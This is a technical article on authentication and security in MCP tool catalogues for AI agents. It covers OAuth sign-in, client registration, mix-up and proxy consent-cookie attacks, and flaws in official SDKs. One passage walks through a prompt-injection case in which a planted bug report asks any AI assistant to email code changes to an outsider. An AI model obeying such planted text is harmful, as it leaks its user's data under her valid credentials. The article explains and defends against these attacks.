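# Security and authentication in shared tool catalogues for AI agents

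## What a shared tool catalogue is and whose permissions it carries

A shared tool catalogue is a collection of tools from many providers, offered to many AI agents through one interface. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next action, then carries it out. A tool is a function in an outside service that the agent can call, such as sending a message or reading a file. Many catalogues now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications find and call tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024.

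Tools act on real accounts, so a call made through a catalogue carries somebody's permissions. A tool that reads mail, for instance, has to read somebody's mail. Suppose an employee of a software company has an AI assistant that can reach her mail, the company's code repository and its issue tracker, where customers and colleagues report bugs. She asks the assistant which open bugs are holding up Friday's release and tells it to write to the people responsible. The assistant searches the tracker, looks through recent code changes and sends three messages in her name. In this example, the mail service, the repository and the tracker are the upstream services, which sit behind the tools and hold her accounts and data.

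Without a common standard, every pairing of an agent with a service needs its own connecting code. For 20 agents and 50 services, that makes 20 × 50 = 1,000 integrations. If the developers of each agent and each service write to one shared interface, the number falls to about 20 + 50 = 70. Anthropic made the same argument when it launched MCP, complaining that every new data source required its own custom implementation. A shared interface reduces the amount of code but not the number of permissions. An employee who wants to reach three services from two different agents may still have to grant access six times, and somebody has to manage the resulting credentials.

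### How an agent calls a tool

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the employee sees, for example Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and that client exchanges messages only with that server. The server offers the tools and answers requests. The employee's assistant is one host with three clients, one each for the mail, repository and tracker servers.

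Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's July 28, 2026 revision, gives the message formats. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally states the inputs the tool accepts. A server may limit this list to the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The host then merges the lists from all its servers and makes the combined list available to the model, as the Model Context Protocol overview explains. When the employee asks about the release, the model picks a tool, such as one that searches issues, and writes its inputs. The host routes that choice to the right client, which sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server does the work in the upstream service and returns a result, often plain text. The host adds this to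 the conversation, and the model reads it before deciding on the next call.

The model receives tool descriptions and tool results as text, alongside the employee's request, and chooses which calls to make. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which in standards language is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Each application's developers decide what the confirmation looks like and how often it appears.

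The servers are meant to stay separate. According to the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), from the same July revision, a server receives only the context it needs, while the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent and security policy. The tracker's server cannot read the employee's mailbox. But the host keeps the results from all three servers in one conversation, so separating the servers does not prevent a sentence from the tracker from affecting what the model then does with her mail.

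A local server runs on the employee's own machine. The host starts it as a program, exchanges messages with it directly and is usually its only user. A remote server runs on someone else's machines, communicates over the web protocol HTTP and typically serves many clients. The software company Sentry, for example, runs one on its own platform. Under the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol authorization specification, a local server should take its credentials from its environment, meaning settings on the machine, and a remote server that restricts access should use a standard web sign-in. Authorization is optional for both.

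In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a local server inside the same trust boundary as the host and point out that a remote server needs the same access control as any other web application. A local server can still do harm, because it may well be a stranger's program running on the employee's computer.

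### Four jobs that go by the name of catalogue

People use "catalogue" and related words for services that do quite different jobs, and these carry very different amounts of the employee's authority.

Listing servers is the lightest of them. The official MCP Registry, which its maintainers still labelled a preview in July 2026, holds only metadata: a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The code is stored in package registries such as npm. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name, so a stranger cannot publish under another company's domain. The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. The employee can therefore learn from a verified name who published a server, but not whether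 the server is safe. None of her credentials pass through the registry.

Smithery also hosts servers that other people wrote. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Smithery builds the code into a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) and puts it online. GitGuardian, a security company that examined the platform in June 2025, found 3,243 applications in Smithery's cloud account, most of them hosted MCP servers. These servers connect to other services, so they need users' credentials. If the employee picks one for her issue tracker, her tracker credential goes to a machine that Smithery controls, where third-party code uses it.

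Composio, which suffered a breach in May 2026, is a credential broker, a service that stores users' tokens and adds them to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds them. Composio's *Authentication* describes the sequence. The employee follows a link and signs in to Gmail, and Composio stores the resulting credentials, encrypted, under a user ID. Later, the agent's application sends that ID with the tool's arguments, and Composio attaches the credential on its own servers and returns the result. The model cannot leak a token it never sees, but it can still use it, because Composio will carry out any call within the limits the developer has set. A broker therefore protects much better against theft from the agent than against misuse through the agent, and it stores many users' tokens in one place.

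A gateway is a service that sits in front of many MCP servers and checks and records every call. Cloudflare, a network company, offers one called MCP server portals. An employee connects her client to a single address and logs in with her company account, and the portal returns the tools that an administrator has enabled for her. For each call, the portal chooses the server, attaches the credentials, forwards the request and keeps a log. The July 2026 revision of the protocol made this easier by requiring two extra headers on HTTP requests, which a gateway can use to route and meter calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Still, a gateway controls only the traffic that goes through it. Cloudflare warns in *MCP server portals*, a page last updated in October 2026, that users blocked by a policy can still connect to a server at its direct address unless the server itself requires a Cloudflare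 login.

One company may do several of these jobs. Cloudflare's portal both keeps credentials and checks calls. An administrator can set it to make requests with the administrator's own login to a server, so an employee's assistant may act with permissions the employee does not have. Docker, known for its container software, does all four jobs. It publishes a catalogue of servers and, according to Docker's *MCP Gateway*, its gateway runs them in isolated containers, supplies their credentials, restricts what they can reach and logs the calls. With Docker's desktop software, the gateway runs in the background on the user's own machine, so this kind of hosting, unlike Smithery's, does not involve handing secrets to a remote platform.

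### Consent, tokens and keys

The crudest way to connect the assistant to the employee's mail would be to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this approach. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow an application to act on an account without giving it the password.

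To access the employee's mail, the assistant must first be registered as a client with the mail provider's authorization server, the service that asks users for consent and issues credentials. The assistant then sends her browser to that server. She logs in there, so her password never reaches the assistant, and approves the permissions it has requested. The server sends her browser back with a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token, a credential that lets its holder make certain requests for a limited time. The assistant attaches this token to every request for her mail. It may also get a refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. With a refresh token, the assistant can keep accessing her mail long after she gave consent.

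She repeats the procedure for the repository and the tracker. MCP often adds another link to the chain, because the MCP server accepts one token from the client and holds another for the upstream service. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth-enabled servers they could test end to end.

Each token has a scope, a named permission such as reading files. If the employee wants only summaries of her mail, she should grant the scope for reading and withhold the one for sending. This is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. How far she can follow this rule depends on the scopes the service offers. Each authorization server defines its own scopes, and no central registry of them exists (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*), so a "read" scope may cover different things at the tracker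 and the repository. A scope for sending mail usually does not limit who the mail goes to.

The authorization server should also issue each token for one server, called the token's audience, and only that server should accept it. If the mail server doesn't check the audience, whoever runs the tracker's server could take the token that the assistant presented there and try it on her mail. Under the November 2025 revision, an MCP server must verify that it is the intended audience of each token it receives, and must not accept or pass along tokens meant for other servers.

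These limits matter because ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any holder can use in the same way, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies the assistant's mail token from a log file can read the employee's mail, and the mail server has no easy way to tell the thief's requests from the assistant's. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less, a fixed audience, a restricted scope and encrypted connections. The first three limit what a thief can do with a stolen token but don't prevent the theft. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, updated this advice in January 2025 and deprecated some ways of using OAuth that had proved less secure.

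An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to identify an account or a developer. It also works for whoever holds it, but it typically stays valid until someone revokes it, and the user copies it from a settings page without seeing a consent screen. Zhou and colleagues add that keys offer no standard way for a user to log in, consent and link an account across different MCP clients. According to GitGuardian, long-lived keys give an attacker more time and make it harder to fine-tune a server's privileges.

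Fixed credentials are nonetheless common. Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,312 relied on API keys or other fixed tokens, 2,428 used OAuth, and 3,233 required no credentials. Those figures describe the link from client to server. For the link from server to upstream service, GitGuardian reported in October 2025 that most servers used fixed keys instead of OAuth, but it gave no count.

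### When every credential is valid

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization settles what the caller may do. The error codes in Jones and Hardt's standard help to keep the two apart. If the assistant's mail token has expired, the mail server should answer with code 401, and the assistant has to get a new token. If the token is good but covers only reading, an attempt to send a message should produce code 403, for insufficient scope. (The official label of code 401 is "Unauthorized", which does not help.)

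Both checks can succeed on a call that the employee never wanted. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model reading it follow an attacker's instructions, can cause such a call. For example, a stranger might file a bug report and add, below an ordinary description, a request that any AI assistant email the latest code changes to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new bugs, her assistant's model reads the report in the same conversation as her question and may follow the stranger's request as well as hers.

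Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The assistant is one here. Its tokens for the repository and for mail are valid, each is used with the server it was issued for, and their scopes permit both reading code and sending messages. If the employee had withheld permission to send mail, the stranger would have received nothing that way. An MCP server that holds a token for the employee's GitHub account can also become a confused deputy, even with no language model involved, if an attacker gets it to treat his request as hers. Zhou and colleagues count this among the threats to remote servers.

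There are three questions to ask about any catalogue: who may connect, which depends on sign-in and client registration; what the credential allows, which depends on its scope, audience and lifetime; and whose instruction caused the call. The protocol gives little help with the last question. A `tools/call` request contains the tool's name, its arguments, and metadata about the protocol version and the client software. A server cannot use those fields to distinguish a call that the employee asked for from one triggered by a stranger's bug report.

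## How MCP signs an agent in to a remote server

When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, the specification had no authorization framework, so developers of remote servers had to devise their own ways to tell callers apart. MCP's maintainers added a framework in March 2025 and have revised it three times since, mostly to keep tokens and authorization codes from reaching the wrong server.

### Five revisions

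The March 26, 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0 that builds in later security advice (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under this design, an MCP server had to log users in and issue tokens itself. The June 18, 2025 revision moved both jobs to a separate authorization server, one of the main changes listed by the OAuth specialist Parecki (2025). The maker of the employee's issue tracker could now keep its existing login system, and its MCP server only had to check tokens. The June revision also required clients to state which server each token was for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

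The November 25, 2025 revision recommended a new way for an application to identify itself, the Client ID Metadata Document. The latest revision, of July 28, 2026, requires clients to check which authorization server has answered them and to tie stored credentials to the server that issued them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists an older registration method, dynamic client registration, as deprecated, meaning that new software should not adopt it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* presents the July changes as refinements of OAuth and the related standard OpenID Connect, and they contain little that would be new to a specialist in those standards.

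Publishing a revision of MCP doesn't update the servers already running. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

### From the refusal to the tool call

Suppose the employee adds the issue tracker to her assistant. The tracker's MCP server is at `mcp.tracker.example`, and its authorization server is at `auth.tracker.example`. The steps below follow *Authorization* in the July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. The addresses are invented, and the messages are shortened.

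The assistant first sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="issues:read"
```

The refusal keeps out a stranger who knows only the server's address. It also gives the assistant the location of a metadata file and the permissions it should request. If the header is missing, the client looks for the file at a standard address on the same server. The file names the authorization server:

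```
{ "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.tracker.example"] }
```

The assistant then fetches a second file, this time from the authorization server:

```
{ "issuer": "https://auth.tracker.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://auth.tracker.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://auth.tracker.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
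  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true }
```

The issuer is the authorization server's official name, written as a web address. The authorization endpoint is the page where the user logs in, and the token endpoint is where the client later collects its token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery*, also from the July 2026 revision, requires the issuer in the file to be identical to the one the client used to find the file. This stops an attacker from publishing, at his own address, a file that gives an honest server's name but lists his own token endpoint. The check does not establish that the authorization server is honest, because an attacker who runs an MCP server can name his own authorization server, and the issuers will match.

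The assistant now needs a client ID that this authorization server will accept. Here it uses the address of a file on its developer's website, `https://assistant.example/client.json`. The file lists the addresses where the authorization server may send the result, so an attacker cannot pose as the assistant and have the result sent to their own website.

Next comes PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the code that the authorization server will send back through the browser. The assistant generates a long random string, the verifier, keeps it secret, and computes a challenge from it:

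```
challenge = BASE64URL( SHA-256( verifier ) )

verifier:  dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
challenge: E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random input from that value. BASE64URL encodes the 256 bits as 43 characters that are safe in a web address. The assistant sends the challenge now and sends the verifier to the token endpoint only at the end. A thief who copies the authorization code from a browser log can't redeem it, because he has seen at most the challenge. The client must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list a supported challenge method.

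The assistant opens the employee's browser at the authorization endpoint with a request like this one (a real client would encode the punctuation):

```
https://auth.tracker.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
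  &state=k7QxW2
  &scope=issues:read
  &resource=https://mcp.tracker.example
```

The `resource` parameter names the MCP server where the client intends to use the token. The authorization server should record that name as the token's audience, so that nobody can use the token at another server. Clients must send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it, but in that case the token may not be restricted to the named server.

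The employee logs in and sees a consent page with the assistant's name and the permissions it requests. Consent stops an application from connecting to her account without her knowledge. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026 revision) describes two more checks. The authorization server must compare the redirect address with the registered ones exactly, so that nobody can divert the authorization code to a phishing site. The client should discard any response whose `state` value differs from the random one it sent, which prevents an attacker from inserting a response from his own login into her session.

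After she approves, the authorization server sends her browser to the assistant's redirect address:

```
http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=Zq81Lm
  &state=k7QxW2
  &iss=https://auth.tracker.example
```

The last entry, `iss`, is the name of the authorization server that produced the code. The assistant recorded the issuer it expected before opening the browser, and it must now compare the two values character by character. An extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. This check stops the mix-up attack, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another.

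If the names match, the assistant exchanges the code for a token:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.tracker.example

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=Zq81Lm
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
&resource=https://mcp.tracker.example
```

The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. If they match, it returns an access token and perhaps a refresh token. When the client has no secret of its own, as here, the authorization server must replace the refresh token at every use so that a thief and the assistant cannot both keep using the same one.

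Now the assistant can call a tool:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.tracker.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_issues

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "search_issues",
              "arguments": { "label": "release-blocker" } } }
```

The client sends the token in a header of every request and never in the web address, because programs often write addresses to logs. The MCP server then checks the token and its audience, which stops an attacker from using a token obtained from another service.

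Developers can easily leave out the audience check, since everything works without it. On October 20, 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript SDK (software development kit, a library for building clients and servers) published five security advisories. One of them, CVE-2026-111771, concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for another service. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the flaw affected versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package. To fix it, developers must install the corrected version and also turn on a setting. At a server with this flaw, a client could follow every rule about the `resource` parameter and gain nothing from it.

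### Three ways to register a client

In traditional OAuth, as Parecki (2025) describes it, a developer registers an application on a service's website and receives a client ID and a secret. This works well when many applications connect to one large service such as Google, but it suits MCP badly. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) describes the usual MCP case, in which a user finds a server and wants to connect to it, but her client's developer has never heard of the server and its operator has never heard of the client.

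Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out three methods in an order of preference.

| Method | Who does the registering | What the authorization server relies on | Position in the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The developer or the user, by hand, beforehand | Its own earlier record of the client | First choice where the client already has credentials |
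| Client ID Metadata Document | Nobody; the authorization server fetches a file from the client's website | Control of the website's domain | Recommended where the two sides have no earlier relationship |
| Dynamic client registration | The client program, at first contact | Whatever the client states about itself | Fallback for older authorization servers; deprecated |

If none of these works, the client asks the user to enter the details herself.

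Pre-registration gives the operator the most control, and Carleton and Parecki still consider it the best method where the two sides know each other. But a developer can't register in advance with servers that don't yet exist, and few users want to copy client IDs and secrets between settings pages.

Dynamic registration removes that work. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to a registration endpoint and immediately gets an ID back. However, the operator has to maintain a database that can grow without limit and whose entries need to expire at some point. The operator also has no evidence that the entries are accurate, so an attacker's program can register under the name of the employee's assistant. On December 1, 2026, security researchers at Salt Labs reported that weaknesses around open dynamic registration could have allowed account takeovers at three services, including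 a payments company. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* notes that each service had a separate weakness and that Salt Labs did not name the services, so the report does not show how widespread the problem is.

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is a web address and the registration is the file found there:

```
{ "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
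  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none" }
```

The authorization server fetches the file over an encrypted connection, checks that the client ID inside exactly matches the file's address, and accepts only the redirect addresses the file lists. The server's operator can choose to accept any client with a valid file or only clients whose files come from certain domains. The same ID works at every authorization server that supports the method, so the client doesn't need to register again when a service changes its login provider.

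The developer of a desktop program now has to host a file on the web, though Carleton and Parecki expect this to be a light burden. The authorization server has to fetch an address from a stranger. An attacker could supply an address inside the operator's private network, so the operator has to check where each address leads before fetching it. The underlying OAuth document is still a draft, and the social network Bluesky was the only notable platform that had implemented it when Carleton and Parecki made their proposal in July 2025.

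Programs on the user's own computer pose a harder problem. Only someone who controls `assistant.example` can publish the file, so the file proves that the assistant's developer approved its contents. But those contents include the redirect address `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`. Here 127.0.0.1, like the name `localhost`, means "this same computer", and 3000 is a port on which a local program can listen. Every computer has that address, and no domain owner controls which program is listening there.

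Suppose the employee has installed a malicious program. It starts a sign-in in her browser with the assistant's genuine client ID and listens on port 3000. The authorization server fetches the genuine file and finds the redirect address in it. She sees the assistant's name on the consent page and approves, and her browser delivers the code to the malicious program. PKCE doesn't help, because the malicious program made the verifier. Checking the `iss` value doesn't help, because the code comes from the expected authorization server.

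Dynamic registration has the same weakness, so the new method is no worse in this respect. Under the July 2026 rules, authorization servers must show the host name of the redirect address and should add a warning when a client lists only local addresses. I doubt many users would understand this warning, since the genuine assistant triggers it too.

Stronger protection would need evidence about the program itself. Carleton and Parecki mention Apple's and Google's systems for confirming that a genuine copy of an app is running, but these do not exist on every platform. A developer could instead run a service that signs a short-lived statement for each genuine copy, although a malicious program might also get signatures from it.

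### The mix-up attack

An employee can be exposed to a mix-up just by connecting the assistant to one bad server, even if there is no malicious program on her computer. Suppose she adds a calendar server without knowing that it belongs to an attacker. Its metadata lists the attacker's own authorization server, `login.attacker.example`. The names in the files match, so discovery succeeds. The assistant records `login.attacker.example` as the expected issuer, makes a verifier and a challenge, and opens her browser at the attacker's authorization page.

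That page immediately forwards the browser to `auth.tracker.example` with a request written by the attacker. The request contains the assistant's real client ID and redirect address, the `state` and challenge copied from the assistant's own request, and the tracker as the `resource`. The employee sees the tracker's genuine consent page, with the name of an assistant she uses every day. If she approves, the tracker's authorization server sends a code to the assistant.

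The assistant has recorded this sign-in as being with `login.attacker.example`, so it sends the code and the verifier to the attacker's token endpoint. The attacker presents both to `auth.tracker.example` and receives a token for the user's tracker account.

PKCE fails here because it protects an authorization code only from someone who lacks the verifier, and the assistant has just given the attacker the verifier. The `resource` parameter also fails, because it determines where a token will work. The attacker requests a token for the tracker and uses it there, so the tracker's MCP server accepts it.

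Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* describes a simpler version, in which the attacker's metadata lists the honest service's login page as the authorization endpoint and the attacker's own address as the token endpoint. The assistant then writes the request itself and names the attacker's MCP server as the `resource`. An authorization server that enforces this parameter could refuse to issue a token for a server it does not recognize. The attacker avoids this check in the more complex version by forwarding the browser and rewriting the request.

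The issuer check works because it ties the code to the server that produced it. The tracker's authorization server adds `iss=https://auth.tracker.example` to its response and sends the browser straight to the assistant, so the attacker cannot edit the response. The assistant expected `https://login.attacker.example`. Because the two issuers differ, the assistant must discard the response before sending the code anywhere.

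All this depends on the honest server sending its name in the `iss` value. Under the July 2026 revision, clients must compare any `iss` value they receive, whatever the metadata contains, but authorization servers only "should" send one. If a response has no `iss` value, the client must reject it when the metadata declares that one will be sent, and otherwise proceeds. In a mix-up, the client is using the attacker's metadata, and the attacker will naturally leave that declaration out. The employee is then safe only if the tracker's authorization server sends its name anyway. The maintainers expect a future revision to turn the "should" into a "must".

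The comparisons during discovery and after consent are both necessary. Without the first, the assistant could accept a file from the attacker's address that gave `https://auth.tracker.example` as its issuer. It would then record the tracker's name, the comparison after consent would succeed, and the code would still go to the attacker's token endpoint.

### The flaw in the official Python SDK

MCP's official Python SDK lacked these checks for much of 2026. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* records a compatibility test on July 31, three days after the new revision came out, in which version 1.29.0 sent the `resource` parameter correctly but did not validate issuers. That version followed the November 2025 revision, so its developers did not yet claim that it met the July rules. But the comparison of names during discovery comes from RFC 8414, an older OAuth standard.

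The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), published on September 29, reports on an advisory from the SDK's maintainers. A malicious MCP server could make a client send its authorization code, PKCE verifier and client secret to a token endpoint the attacker controlled. The security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test and obtained a valid access token from the real login service, with every permission the application had. Losing the client secret may be worse, since it keeps working until someone changes it.

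An attacker could have done this in two ways, which correspond to the two comparisons. He could serve metadata that named the real login service but listed his own token endpoint. The check during discovery catches this because the name in the file differs from the address that supplied it. He could also use his own server's name and send the user to the real login page. The check on `iss` catches this, provided the real service sends the value. Either way, the employee would have seen a genuine login page and had no reason for suspicion.

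Some clients sign in with no person present, such as a program that copies bug reports into a database every night. Such a client sends its secret or a signed statement directly to the token endpoint. There is no browser or consent step, so no response arrives with an `iss` value to compare. The client's only defence is to know beforehand which authorization server its credentials belong to. The July 2026 revision also requires clients to store credentials under the issuer's name and forbids using them with any other issuer. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 for these unattended clients and 6.5 where a person has to start the sign-in.

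The flaw affected programs that used SDK versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 or 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 as a client over HTTP with one of the SDK's built-in OAuth components. It did not affect servers built with the SDK or clients of local servers. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw by establishing which login service to expect before fetching any details, and rejecting details that name a different one.

The advisory warns, though, that for the two components that serve unattended clients, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", which means the developer has to name the authorization server in the program. The SDK's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, confirms that without this setting the client will use whichever authorization server discovery produces. Omitting the setting now triggers a warning, and version 3.0 will require it. In version 1.30.0, the warning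 belongs to a category that Python hides by default, so a developer could install the update, see no message and believe the program was safe.

Upgrading the SDK does not remove client registrations stored before the fix. These have no issuer name, and The Hacker News advises deleting them once. Anyone whose client may have connected to an untrusted server should also change the client secret and revoke the client's tokens.

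The Python case suggests that the July design is sound on this point, since its rules cover both versions of the attack and the unattended clients. It also shows that much depends on the libraries, because most assistant developers will never write the code that compares issuers themselves and may not notice if the SDK omits it.

### Calls outside the protection of the flow

The July 2026 revision keeps authorization optional, so a remote server that offers its tools to anyone still conforms to the protocol. Local servers still get their credentials from their environment. If the employee runs the tracker's server on her own laptop with an API key in its settings, she sees no consent page, and PKCE, audience checks and issuer checks are not used.

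Dynamic registration is deprecated but should remain in the specification until July 2027 or later, because the maintainers' new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. Clients that support it as a fallback will keep using it with authorization servers that offer nothing better.

Sign-in covers only the connection to the server. The employee consents once, and none of the checks in the flow tests why the assistant makes a later call. If a stranger's bug report causes the assistant to call a tracker tool, the call still passes every check.

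## Servers that sign in to other services: a consent attack and a survey

In the sign-in above, the issue tracker's authorization server accepted the assistant as a new client on first contact. Few services support this kind of dynamic registration. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers tested supported it, and Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users* names Google and GitHub among the services without it. An operator who wants to offer such a service to any assistant has to put something in between, usually an MCP server. The operator registers the MCP server with the upstream service once, by hand, and assistants then register with the MCP server.

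Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the protocol maintainers' guidance for developers, calls this arrangement an MCP proxy server. The proxy acts as an authorization server that issues tokens to the assistant and as an ordinary client that requests tokens from the upstream service.

### Two sign-ins and two tokens

Suppose the company keeps its code with a hosting service whose authorization server, `auth.code.example`, accepts no unknown clients. The employee's assistant reaches the code through a proxy at `mcp.code.example`. The proxy's operator has registered it with the hosting service under the client ID `repo-proxy`. Obsidian Security sets out the sign-in that follows, which in this example runs like this:

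1. The assistant learns from the proxy's metadata that the proxy is its own authorization server. It registers there and receives an ID, `client-71`.
2. The assistant opens the employee's browser at the proxy's authorization endpoint.
3. The proxy sends the browser on to `auth.code.example` with a new request under the ID `repo-proxy` and a fresh `state` value. It has to keep track of which client this value belongs to, so that it can later send the employee back to the right program.
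4. The employee logs in and approves. The hosting service sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for an upstream token and keeps the token.
5. The proxy makes a second code and sends the browser to the assistant with it. The assistant exchanges this code at the proxy for an MCP token.

| | MCP token | Upstream token |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The proxy | The hosting service |
| Who holds it | The assistant | The proxy |
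| Where it works | At the proxy | At the hosting service |
| Which client it names | `client-71` | `repo-proxy` |

When the employee asks about recent code changes, the assistant presents the first token to the proxy, and the proxy uses the second to fetch the changes. The hosting service has only one registered client, the proxy, however many assistants use it. When the employee clicked "approve" on the hosting service's page, she approved the proxy, and the page did not have to name her assistant.

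### The attack, step by step

Many login services remember a user's consent so that they don't have to ask again at every sign-in. In the attack that Model Context Protocol's guidance describes, the hosting service does this with a consent cookie, a small record that the employee's browser stores and sends back on later visits. The cookie records that she has approved `repo-proxy`. An attacker can then proceed as follows:

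1. He registers a client of his own with the proxy. He can give it any name, and he lists a redirect address on his own website.
2. He sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for this client, perhaps in a message about a failed build.
3. She clicks on it. The proxy forwards her browser to the hosting service under the ID `repo-proxy`, as it does for every client.
4. The hosting service finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
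5. The proxy exchanges the code for an upstream token to the employee's account. It then makes its own code for the client that started the sign-in, which is the attacker's, and sends her browser to his website with it.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for an MCP token and calls the proxy's tools as the employee.

The user sees only her browser passing through a few addresses. The upstream token never leaves the proxy, but the attacker doesn't need it, because the proxy will use it for him. He can do whatever the proxy's tools allow within the permissions she granted earlier.

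The checks from the previous section don't stop this attack. The attacker's client started the sign-in, so he holds the PKCE verifier. The redirect address matches the registered one exactly, and the proxy is the audience of the token it issues. The attack works because the proxy acts as a confused deputy, letting one client use the consent the employee gave to another.

According to the guidance, the attack needs all four of these conditions:

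- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the upstream authorization server.
- The proxy lets clients register dynamically.
- The upstream authorization server sets a consent cookie after the first approval.
- The proxy does not get the user's consent for each client before it forwards her upstream.

The fourth condition is the only one the proxy's operator can always remove. The operator can do little about the first if the upstream service has no dynamic registration, and nothing about the third. GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026), an advisory on a flaw of this kind, states that skipping the consent page for a known client is not in itself a vulnerability, since many login services do so legitimately. The second condition should become rarer now that dynamic registration is deprecated, but Client ID Metadata Documents would not remove the danger by themselves. An attacker can publish such a file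 on his own domain, listing his own redirect address, and a proxy that accepts any valid file would accept his.

### Consent for each client

Under the July 2026 revision, a proxy with a fixed upstream ID must obtain the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards the user to the upstream service (Model Context Protocol). The proxy keeps a list of the client IDs each user has approved. If a client is not on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the upstream permissions it requests and the redirect address.

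This stops the attack between the second and third steps. When the employee clicks the link, she sees a page asking whether an unfamiliar client may use her code repository. The page also shows that the client will send the result to an unfamiliar website. The hosting service's cookie no longer matters, because her browser has not yet reached that service.

The redirect address is the most useful item on the consent page, because an attacker can copy the name of the employee's real assistant but has to list an address where he can receive the code. Obsidian Security found proxies whose consent pages showed neither the name nor the address, so users had nothing to base a decision on.

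A consent page also fails if the attacker can approve it himself. Obsidian Security found that an attacker could start a sign-in for his own client in his own browser, approve the proxy's page and stop when the proxy redirected him to the upstream service. He could then send the redirect URL to a victim. Her browser would go straight to the upstream service, which had a record of her earlier consent to the proxy, and the proxy would receive a valid code with a `state` value that belonged to the attacker's client. The proxy had a record of consent for that client, but it came from the attacker rather than the victim whose account was now open.

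The MCP server of Square, a payments company, had this flaw. Anyone who had previously connected to it could lose control of their account with one click. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security reached merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but clients registered before the fix kept working, including any that belonged to attackers.

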